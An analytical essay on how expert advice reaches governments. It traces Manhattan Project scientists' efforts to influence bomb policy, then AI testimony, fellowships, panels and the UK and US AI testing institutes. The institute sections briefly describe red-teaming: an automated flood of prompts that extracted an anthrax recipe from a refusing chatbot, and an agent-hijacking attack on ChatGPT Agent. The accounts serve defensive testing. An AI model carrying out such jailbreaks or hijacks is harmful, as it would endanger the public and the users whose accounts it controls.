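Many scientists of the Manhattan Project, the US Army's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, never got their advice to the people making the decisions, whereas in the experiments on advice every estimate reached the decision-maker. The scientists tried private meetings, a committee report, a petition and finally a public campaign, and only the campaign clearly changed a decision.

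General Leslie Groves ran the project, and its scientists worked at separate secret sites. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, or Met Lab, had built the first reactor and worked out how to make plutonium. Los Alamos in New Mexico, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the bombs.

### Niels Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist with a Nobel Prize, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British scientists on the atomic bomb project. He expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb eventually, whatever the Americans did. He therefore wanted Britain and the US to tell the Soviets about the project and propose international control before the first bomb was ready. He thought the same offer would sound like a threat if it came after they had used one.

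Bohr had unusual access for someone with no post in the British or American government. Sir John Anderson, the British minister responsible for the bomb, agreed with him, and Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, put his ideas to President Roosevelt. Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944, but the meeting went badly. He then sent a letter, *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), that praised the American project and warned that the weapon might change relations between countries. Wellerstein (2012) writes in *What Bohr told Beria* that none of this had any effect on Churchill. Roosevelt met Bohr in August and seemed more sympathetic.

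In September Churchill and Roosevelt met at Roosevelt's house in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a short agreement, the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944). They rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to reach an international agreement on its control. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Bohr was not a spy, though the Soviets did have spies in the project, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team.

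Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, was responsible for the project but had no reliable copy of this agreement after Roosevelt died. He had to ask the British for a photocopy in 1945, according to the editors' notes to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Eleven days after the Hyde Park meeting, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime research, made a similar case to Stimson. They warned of an arms race and the limits of secrecy, and wanted international inspection, as Burr (2005) describes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of documents with commentary. Unlike Bohr, they had posts that let them keep raising the subject. In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise him on atomic questions and appointed them both.

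### The Franck Report and the scientific panel, June 1945

The Interim Committee's scientific panel consisted of Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab. On 31 May the committee agreed that the best target would be "a vital war plant employing a large number of workers", with their houses close around it.

In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1990), Arneson, the committee's secretary, said that Stimson never asked the committee for an opinion on using the bomb. But a memo that Arneson wrote on 6 June 1945 lists target criteria and an attack "without prior warning" among the committee's actions, and it is better evidence than his memory 44 years later.

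On 2 June, Compton told his Chicago staff about the committee's findings, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The committee had already recommended a surprise attack. Nine days later, seven of the staff, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a report opposing such an attack.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the US could not stay safe by keeping its nuclear methods secret, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics. Nor could the US monopolize the world's uranium, because the Soviet Union probably had its own. A larger stockpile of bombs would not help much against an enemy that struck first. The report concluded that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a country that had secretly built an atomic bomb and suddenly used it would struggle to win anyone's trust.

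The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations "on the desert or a barren island". The US might still use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved. The report argued that even if an arms race was unavoidable, the US should want to delay it, because the US needed five or six years to build a large stockpile and other countries would join the race only reluctantly while they could only guess whether a bomb would work.

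Their technical forecasts were mixed. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in 1949. But they thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be ten years away, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki less than two months later was about that powerful. This mistake weakened their case because they had doubted that the first bombs would be strong enough to break Japan's will. Others also underestimated the bomb. Arneson recalled that officials had to revise the president's planned announcement after the first test because the bomb was more powerful than expected.

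Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left it with an assistant. Compton had attached a note in which he complained that the report left out the lives the bomb would probably save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report, but his special assistant, George Harrison, summarised its main arguments for him in a memo on 26 June. The committee had already reaffirmed its advice on 21 June.

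The scientific panel had meanwhile reached the opposite conclusion. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* on 16 June that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed with one another, and said they had no special competence in political and military problems.

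The two groups knew much the same physics, so technical knowledge can't explain why they disagreed. Knowledge of the war probably can't either, because Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the panel's members had known almost nothing about the military situation in Japan. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that the Chicago scientists had finished their main task, which gave them more time and distance for second thoughts. The government had also chosen the panel's four members, three of whom directed laboratories. Officials may be more likely to trust scientists who already think somewhat as they do.

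The committee's decision matched the panel's advice, but this is poor evidence that the panel influenced it, because the panel had endorsed what the committee already planned. The panel also made a less convenient proposal, that the US should tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and invite suggestions for cooperation. Many scientists who disagreed on other questions wanted to inform the Soviets. The committee took up the proposal, and at the Potsdam conference in July President Truman mentioned to Stalin a new weapon of unusual force, but he did not say it was atomic or propose cooperation.

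### Szilard's petition and the Chicago poll, July 1945

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had helped start the American bomb effort, was one of Franck's co-authors. In May he had visited James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but failed to persuade him. In July he turned to a petition.

Szilard's first version, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in that phase of the war, and 59 people at the Met Lab signed it. He rewrote it to broaden support. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Despite this large concession, only 70 people signed, including Szilard.

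Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that Groves waited until August to send it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Like Rodney Rocha's request for pictures of Columbia, the petition was stopped without anyone having to refuse it.

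*The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir by Gest, who signed the petition at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, quotes Szilard as no longer expecting to prevent the bombing. Szilard's reasons for petitioning were partly moral, and in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded colleagues that people blamed ordinary Germans for staying silent about Nazi crimes.

Some signers may have been punished for signing Szilard's petition. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the archives, found two later lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but the lists alone don't prove that anyone lost a job over the petition.

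Compton also had a colleague, Farrington Daniels, poll the Chicago scientists. According to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), the poll took place shortly before the first test. Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
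| Give a demonstration in the US with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option, a "military demonstration", was also the vaguest. If it meant bombing a real target, 61 per cent of the voters accepted an attack on Japan as the first step. If it meant a harmless display, 83 per cent wanted to demonstrate the bomb before any full use. Compton forwarded the result on 24 July and wrote that he also preferred the military demonstration. The order to bomb went out the next day, and the option was vague enough that people could regard the bombing of Hiroshima as the demonstration.

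### Could the scientists have prevented the bombing?

Historians disagree about whether Truman had a decision left to make. As Burr summarises the dispute, Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that he made "a real decision", choosing among several forms of diplomacy and war. If they are right, better advice might have changed his mind, and the petition's delay mattered. Barton Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the US would use the bomb, and Robert Norris calls Truman's part a decision not to override existing plans. If either of them is right, the petition would have achieved very little even if it had reached him in time.

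The documents give each side some support. At Hyde Park in 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill said only that they "might perhaps, after mature consideration" use the bomb against Japan. But Groves wrote in his April 1945 briefing for Truman that Japan was the target and had always been expected to be. Stimson persuaded Truman to remove Kyoto, Japan's old capital, from the target list, so the plans weren't completely fixed. But Stimson could speak to the president in person, and he asked only that a different city be bombed.

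People with much better access than the Chicago scientists failed to win any larger change. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning. Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard raised this with Truman directly, but Bernstein notes that Bard later denied it and that the White House appointment logs support his denial. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Japan, urged Truman to promise that Japan could keep its emperor. He failed too, which favours Bernstein's view.

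Truman could also have easily answered Szilard's final petition by telling the signers that he had met their main condition. On 26 July the US, Britain and China published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept them. The declaration did not, however, mention the atomic bomb or guarantee the emperor's position.

The Franck Report might even have backfired with some readers. Sherwin observes that the scientists who wrote it and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack to shock the Soviets. The scientists feared that shock, while Stimson had been calling the bomb a "master card" in diplomacy. So the scientists probably couldn't have prevented the bombing after May 1945, even if the full report had reached Truman on time. The report had more success after it was published in May 1946. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate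 the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016) describes it as the seminal document on nuclear arms control.

### The campaign for civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic research. Atomic Archive reports that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found it acceptable, with some misgivings. Many Chicago scientists again disagreed with Oppenheimer. They and many at Oak Ridge opposed the bill, partly because security breaches could bring ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

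The bill's sponsors held a single day of hearings, according to Arneson. Scientists from the project's four main sites then arranged to meet senators three times a week, as the American Physical Society recounts. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator, used a parliamentary manoeuvre to delay the bill. Truman had withdrawn his support before the end of November. Brien McMahon, a new Democratic senator, introduced a rival bill on 20 December, and Groves opposed it.

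The War Department further angered the scientists that November when it ordered the immediate destruction of Japan's cyclotrons, machines for nuclear physics research. Arneson says he told Harrison that this was a mistake and suggested asking Bush, who had already gone home. Arneson then suggested Oppenheimer, but Harrison decided to let Groves have what he wanted. The department later apologised for the destruction.

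Truman signed McMahon's Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Time reported that the House had wanted a military officer on the new Atomic Energy Commission but gave way to the Senate, so all five commissioners would be civilians. There is good evidence that the scientists had influence, because the administration had first supported a different bill. They were not the only influence, since the hurried hearings had also annoyed people in Washington, and McMahon and Vandenberg had their own reasons to want a say. But without the scientists, the senators would have had far more trouble arguing with the Army about atomic energy.

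The scientists did not get everything they wanted. The Act created a Military Liaison Committee, and Arneson told the secretary of war that this was enough to guarantee the military's participation. The Act also kept strict secrecy, although freer exchange among scientists had been one of the campaign's main aims. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

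### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

The Act also made scientists formal advisers through the commission's nine-member General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. After the first Soviet test, the commission asked the committee whether to start an all-out, or "crash", programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, the commissioners said that such a weapon could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

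This time the advisers were well informed. Atomic Archive's *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (1949) shows that they met a State Department official, the commission's intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before writing their advice on 30 October. All eight members present opposed a crash programme. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had sent a letter in which he leaned reluctantly towards supporting one.

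The eight disagreed about how firmly the US should renounce the weapon. Six, including Oppenheimer, thought it should never be built. In their annex, excerpted in *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (Oppenheimer, 1949), they wrote that its "extreme dangers to mankind" wholly outweighed any military advantage. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon evil in any light, but wanted the US to invite other countries to renounce it too and to make its own commitment depend on the Soviet response. Fermi later testified that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, edited by Polenberg, 2002).

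Other eminent physicists, including Edward Teller and Lawrence, wanted the bomb. They had powerful allies in the commissioner Lewis Strauss, the Joint Chiefs and McMahon, whose bill the scientists had supported in 1946. The commissioners disagreed among themselves and told Truman that they could not settle the question. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes, asked whether the Soviets could build such a weapon and approved further work on it.

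The US tested its first full hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1955. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), Herbert York judged that the advice Truman rejected had been basically correct. York thought the US could have held back safely, because its fission bombs already gave it a strong deterrent and it would have had time to respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. His opinion carries some weight because he had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which designed such weapons. But Truman did not know in 1950 how fast the Soviets would move. Andrei Sakharov, who helped build the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov's account counts against Fermi and Rabi's hope for a joint pledge more than against York's argument, which did not depend on Soviet restraint.

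### Oppenheimer's clearance, 1954

Advisers needed a security clearance to see secret atomic work, and the commission could end their access by withdrawing it. In December 1953, with Strauss now its chairman, the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. The charges covered his past links with Communists, most of which the government had known about for years, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

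At the hearing the following spring, the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned Oppenheimer closely about the 1949 advice. In an exchange quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that his annex had opposed the whole programme and not only a crash programme. Rabi told the panel that Oppenheimer was only a consultant, and "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him". The panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract expired.

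The commission based its 1954 decision to deny Oppenheimer clearance on his character and associations, and he had admitted lying to security officers during the war. But his unwelcome advice may also have counted against him. The panel's majority had criticised his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, and Strauss had been on the other side of that argument. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because of its flawed process. Nobody can know how many scientists kept quiet after 1954 because of what had happened to him.

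### Timing, access, unity and allies

| Attempt | Timing | Access | Agreement among experts | Political allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr, 1944 | Before a bomb existed | Met both leaders | Bush and Conant had similar views | Anderson, Frankfurter | Leaders rejected it |
| Franck Report, 1945 | After the committee's first recommendation | Stimson's assistants | Divided | Bard, in part | No change |
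| Szilard's petition, 1945 | Three weeks before Hiroshima | None | Divided | None | Truman never saw it |
| Civilian control, 1945–46 | Before Congress voted | Senators, press and public | Divided at first | McMahon, Vandenberg | Mostly succeeded |
| Hydrogen bomb advice, 1949 | Before Truman decided | Formal advisers | Committee nearly united, others opposed | Some commissioners | Truman overruled it |

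Lack of access explains why the petition failed, but not why Bohr and the 1949 committee did. Unity doesn't explain the results well either, because the 1945 campaign succeeded even though the most famous scientists had accepted the Army's May-Johnson bill. It may matter more whether the other side can find experts who will fight for its position. Lawrence and Oppenheimer only tolerated the May-Johnson bill, but Teller and Lawrence lobbied hard for the hydrogen bomb.

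McMahon's side won both times, which suggests that a committed ally in Congress helped more than a seat on a committee. With so few cases, though, it's hard to separate the effect of an ally from the appeal of the proposal. The scientists who wanted civilian control asked politicians to take power from the Army, which many politicians liked. But Bohr, Franck, Szilard and the 1949 committee asked leaders to give up a military advantage during a war or while facing a hostile rival.

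Secrecy made it harder for the scientists to influence decisions. The Chicago scientists lost every argument inside the project and won only after they could take their case to the Senate and the newspapers. The advisers of 1949 had far better access to the government than the Chicago group did, but they could not publish their report, and most of it stayed classified until 1974.

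## How technical knowledge about AI reaches governments

The Atomic Energy Act gave Oppenheimer's committee a permanent role advising on nuclear weapons. People who understand AI reach governments through looser arrangements. They testify to legislators, work in legislators' offices for a year or so, write international reports or take jobs in government testing institutes. The institutes have the best record of bringing about change, although most of the changes they can point to happened inside AI companies rather than in government policy.

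### Testimony

Legislators can question an expert in public at a hearing, usually for a few hours and alongside other witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. They lasted 15 hours in all, and 21 people testified.

Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the list in the paper's appendix is more mixed. Of the 21 witnesses, Leach classes eight as industry alone (among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), three as partly industry, and two as formerly industry. Industry's share is therefore 38 per cent if only the first group is counted and 62 per cent if all three are. One of the three classed as partly industry is Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who had called for a pause in AI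 development, so he was unlikely to be speaking for the companies.

According to Leach, industry witnesses put forward three ideas that senators then repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must stay ahead of China's. Altman, for instance, hoped future tools would help cure cancer and said current ones could not. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses and did not mention that limit. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, warned senators against copying China's approach.

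Leach argues that this framing left little room for slowing AI down. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had signed a 2023 open letter asking labs to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Both testified at the second hearing, where Blumenthal, the chairman, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The experts had access, and Blumenthal knew what they wanted. He treated a pause as something that would or wouldn't happen by itself, though he could have proposed a law to bring it about.

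The quotations are weaker evidence that senators got these ideas from industry witnesses, because the senators voiced them first. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, used the same image at the third. Senator Chris Coons raised his worry about Chinese values at the first hearing, and Gupta didn't testify until the fifth. The senators may have heard these ideas earlier from lobbyists, or they may already have believed them.

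Leach did not test whether the testimony changed any law, and nobody seems to have documented such a change. The testimony may have shaped a proposed law that Congress did not pass. Altman told the first hearing that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, proposed a law with a licensing body.

Legislators can learn more from witnesses who have a stake in an issue if they question them well. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent questionnaires to 12 decision-makers in North America and Europe. One, an anonymous senator and former entrepreneur, said he couldn't follow so many issues without the help of interest groups. He asks each group who disagrees with it and why, and if he later finds a major objection that the group left out, he discounts what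 it told him. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it works only if the people with the objection can reach him too.

### Congress's own advisers

The US Congress once employed a large group of technical experts to advise it. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment to study questions chosen by its committees, overseen by a board with equal numbers from both parties. The office produced about 750 reports, on subjects from nuclear war to computer security. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and looked for spending to cut. The office, which cost about $22 million a year, closed in September 1995.

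The office's defenders said its review of a Social Security Administration plan to buy computers had saved $368 million. If so, the review is a good example of technical advice changing a decision, though the figure comes from people who were trying to save the office. Critics complained that the office's reports took too long and that other bodies could do the work.

No single body replaced the Office of Technology Assessment. The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members of Congress and summarises what others have found. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, began writing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Neither has a board of legislators from both parties that chooses the technical questions and so has some stake in the answers. There is no documented case of one of their reports changing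 a federal decision about frontier AI.

The old office was criticised as slow, and slowness would be a much bigger problem for a revived one. An 18-month study could describe how to organise an inspection regime, but its account of what the latest models can do would be out of date. Still, the old office's budget was more than twice what the US now spends on its AI testing centre, even before adjusting for inflation.

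### Staff on loan

Fellowships place technical people in legislators' offices and government agencies, usually for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run one since 1973. TechCongress, which places technologists, began in 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which focuses on AI and other emerging technologies, followed in 2022. An outside funder often pays the salary, so an office without the budget for a machine learning specialist can get one at almost no cost. The fellow can explain a technical paper the day before a hearing, or tell a legislator when a witness has avoided a question.

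Critics say the funders gain influence this way. In 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The critics thought Horizon's fellows drew attention away from present harms such as bias and towards licensing rules that might protect the leading labs from competitors. Horizon denied directing its fellows' work. Politico later reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and NVIDIA had helped fund AI fellows whom the science association placed in Senate offices.

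The criticism has some force even if the funder gives no orders. A programme chooses whom to accept, and people who apply to a fellowship on AI risk tend to think that AI is risky. But an office without a fellow relies more on whoever asks for a meeting, and companies can afford to ask often, so it isn't neutral either. Publishing who pays each fellow would let colleagues take that into account when they judge the advice, and funding the same posts with public money would remove most of the problem.

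No decision about AI has been publicly attributed to a fellow. This is weak evidence that fellows lack influence, because their advice is confidential and any changes that result are made under the legislator's name.

### International panels

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, is the most prominent attempt to state what scientists agree on. Its contributors review published research and do not recommend policies. On the day the second edition came out, in February 2026, a member of the House of Lords described it as the work of 100 experts from 30 countries, according to the transcript from Westminster Brief. The peer cited its finding that general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected, and asked the government to set up a working group of British experts to look into it.

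The UN has its own 40-member scientific panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel issued a brief in September 2026. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, and like Bengio's group, it is meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

Such panels mainly help governments that have few AI specialists of their own, and they make it harder for a minister to claim that scientists disagree about everything. But they work from published evidence, and the most important facts about a new model are often unpublished. An annual report could not have helped US officials decide what to do about Fable 5, which was three days old. There is no documented case of either panel changing a particular decision.

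### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government went further and hired people to test the models itself, at an institute that Rishi Sunak announced in November 2023, when he was prime minister. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak traces the institute to a meeting that year with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who told him that AI's pace of progress surprised even them. If he remembers this correctly, it may be the clearest case of people from the labs changing what a government did, but they got the meeting because they ran the companies.

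The newspaper put the AI Security Institute's staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, but the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff alone. It has £66 million a year and priority use of public supercomputers. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The director appointed in August 2026, Henry de Zoete, is by contrast a government adviser and start-up founder who had helped set up the institute, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports. He took over from an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

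Much of the staff's work is attacking AI systems to see which attacks succeed. In one test, they asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of varied prompts until it gave them a recipe. They have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested, and they report these to the company.

Some of these reports changed what a lab did. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that watch for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others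 by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining its filters.

OpenAI published this account to advertise its cooperation, but a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own products. The institute also considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. The changes altered something OpenAI was already building, which makes them similar to the improved letters that American cities were most likely to keep using. There is no similar record of the institute stopping or delaying a release.

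The institute can't fine a company, demand a model or block one. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers are not told how the top models are trained, while the institute says it has privileged access to the companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if the companies share a lot about their safeguards and little about their training methods.

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, also complained about the limits of advice, in another transcript from Westminster Brief. She pointed out that the institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. That may not be a failure of testing, since the institute concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But even if its staff had foreseen the images, they could only have asked xAI to act.

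### Losing and regaining access in 2026

The institute also depends on companies and the US government for the models it tests. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, the first time the company had left it out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

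It isn't certain who made that decision. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, but *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, mentions reports that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until it finished a US review. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He admitted that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

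In the same speech, Narayan set out the government's plans for dealing with AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

Parliament has also struggled to get information from the institute. In a letter published by UK Parliament in September, a House of Commons committee complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. It waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when members would be away. The institute also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. There are good reasons to withhold dangerous details, such as how to make anthrax, but legislators can't consider advice that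 isn't shared with them.

### The US testing centre

The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget has stayed at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

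Its staff can do the work. In July 2025 they found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. At first they thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked in about half of their attempts. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

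The centre has also had technically trained leaders, but it hasn't kept them. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026. The White House asked him to resign within days, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, lasted three months. The acting director is Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, as Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* explains. He also runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent body.

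A director who has just left a lab has a conflict of interest when he tests that lab's models, but there are milder remedies than excluding him. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Some US officials thought Burns had to leave because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Barring a lab's former employees also excludes many of the people who know how frontier models work.

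The same article reports that in June the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the new executive order. The centre continued testing models and sharing results within the government. OpenAI, whose products the centre tests, argued for giving it more resources and responsibilities. The website of NIST, the centre's parent body, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt was not quite total. The centre's official duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which fits poorly with its work of looking for faults in those technologies.

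In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, says that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Former officials, speaking anonymously in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that by November officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff would alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would find it hard to tell because so little is published.

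Fable's withdrawal, which followed a finding at Amazon rather than at the centre, is the best available test of whether the centre affects government decisions. The centre did review Anthropic's new safeguards before the government lifted its controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic said its new filter blocked the technique 99.9 per cent of the time. The review may well have reassured the officials who lifted the controls. But nobody has published the review's results or said what would have happened if they had been bad, so the review is not a documented case of influence.

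### Too few experts, or experts with too little power

The US centre is short of people and money. Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that the specialists the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, the congressman with a degree in AI, would double the centre's budget to $20 million, but he thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

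Governments can recruit technical experts despite low pay. The British institute pays staff below its senior leadership at most £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, which is almost exactly the 2025 maximum on the main US federal pay scale. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. The institute had enough money to create about 100 posts, and it could offer interesting work on unreleased models. A US centre with Obernolte's $100 million could probably do the same if recruits expected it to survive the next reorganisation.

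But more staff would not have got the British testers access to Mythos 5.1, and more money would not have let the American testers publish, because those decisions were made by people with authority over the testers or the models. One official who answered Mackenzie and colleagues' questionnaire works on AI policy for a national government, doing research for senior civil servants and observing meetings, but does not help draft the rules. Hiring ten more people in that role would improve the briefing papers but might not change anything else.

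Britain has many specialists in government but no law that lets them act on a bad test result. The US government has shown that it can take a model off the market, but its own testers have had little visible part in using that power.

One argument for leaving the testers without power is that a company might be much less open with a body that could block its next product, and would bring its lawyers to the weekly meetings. OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts so that the British testers could keep attacking, and let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models. But voluntary access can end within a week, as it did in September.

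The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets the standards that manufacturers must meet, which suggests that one agency can both test a technology and regulate it. But the agency can buy cars from a dealer, while unreleased AI models are not for sale, so a government that wants to test one without the lab's permission needs a law that authorizes it.

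## What AI lab staff can force their employers to do

Governments rely on AI labs for access to unreleased models, and the labs rely on researchers and engineers, who can refuse a project or leave for a competitor. These employees have no formal authority over contracts or releases, but they can make some decisions harder for the people who do.

### The argument from scarcity

*Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist who invests in AI and published by Brookings in early 2025, argues that AI lab staff have power over their employers. Most technology companies can choose among thousands of people for a job, but one AI expert told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and new experts take years to train. Standout researchers were earning $5 million or more a year. A lab that loses such people may not recover, so its executives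 have to listen to them. The writer also expects staff to use this power well, because they know which fixes work and have less reason than their leaders to maximise the share price.

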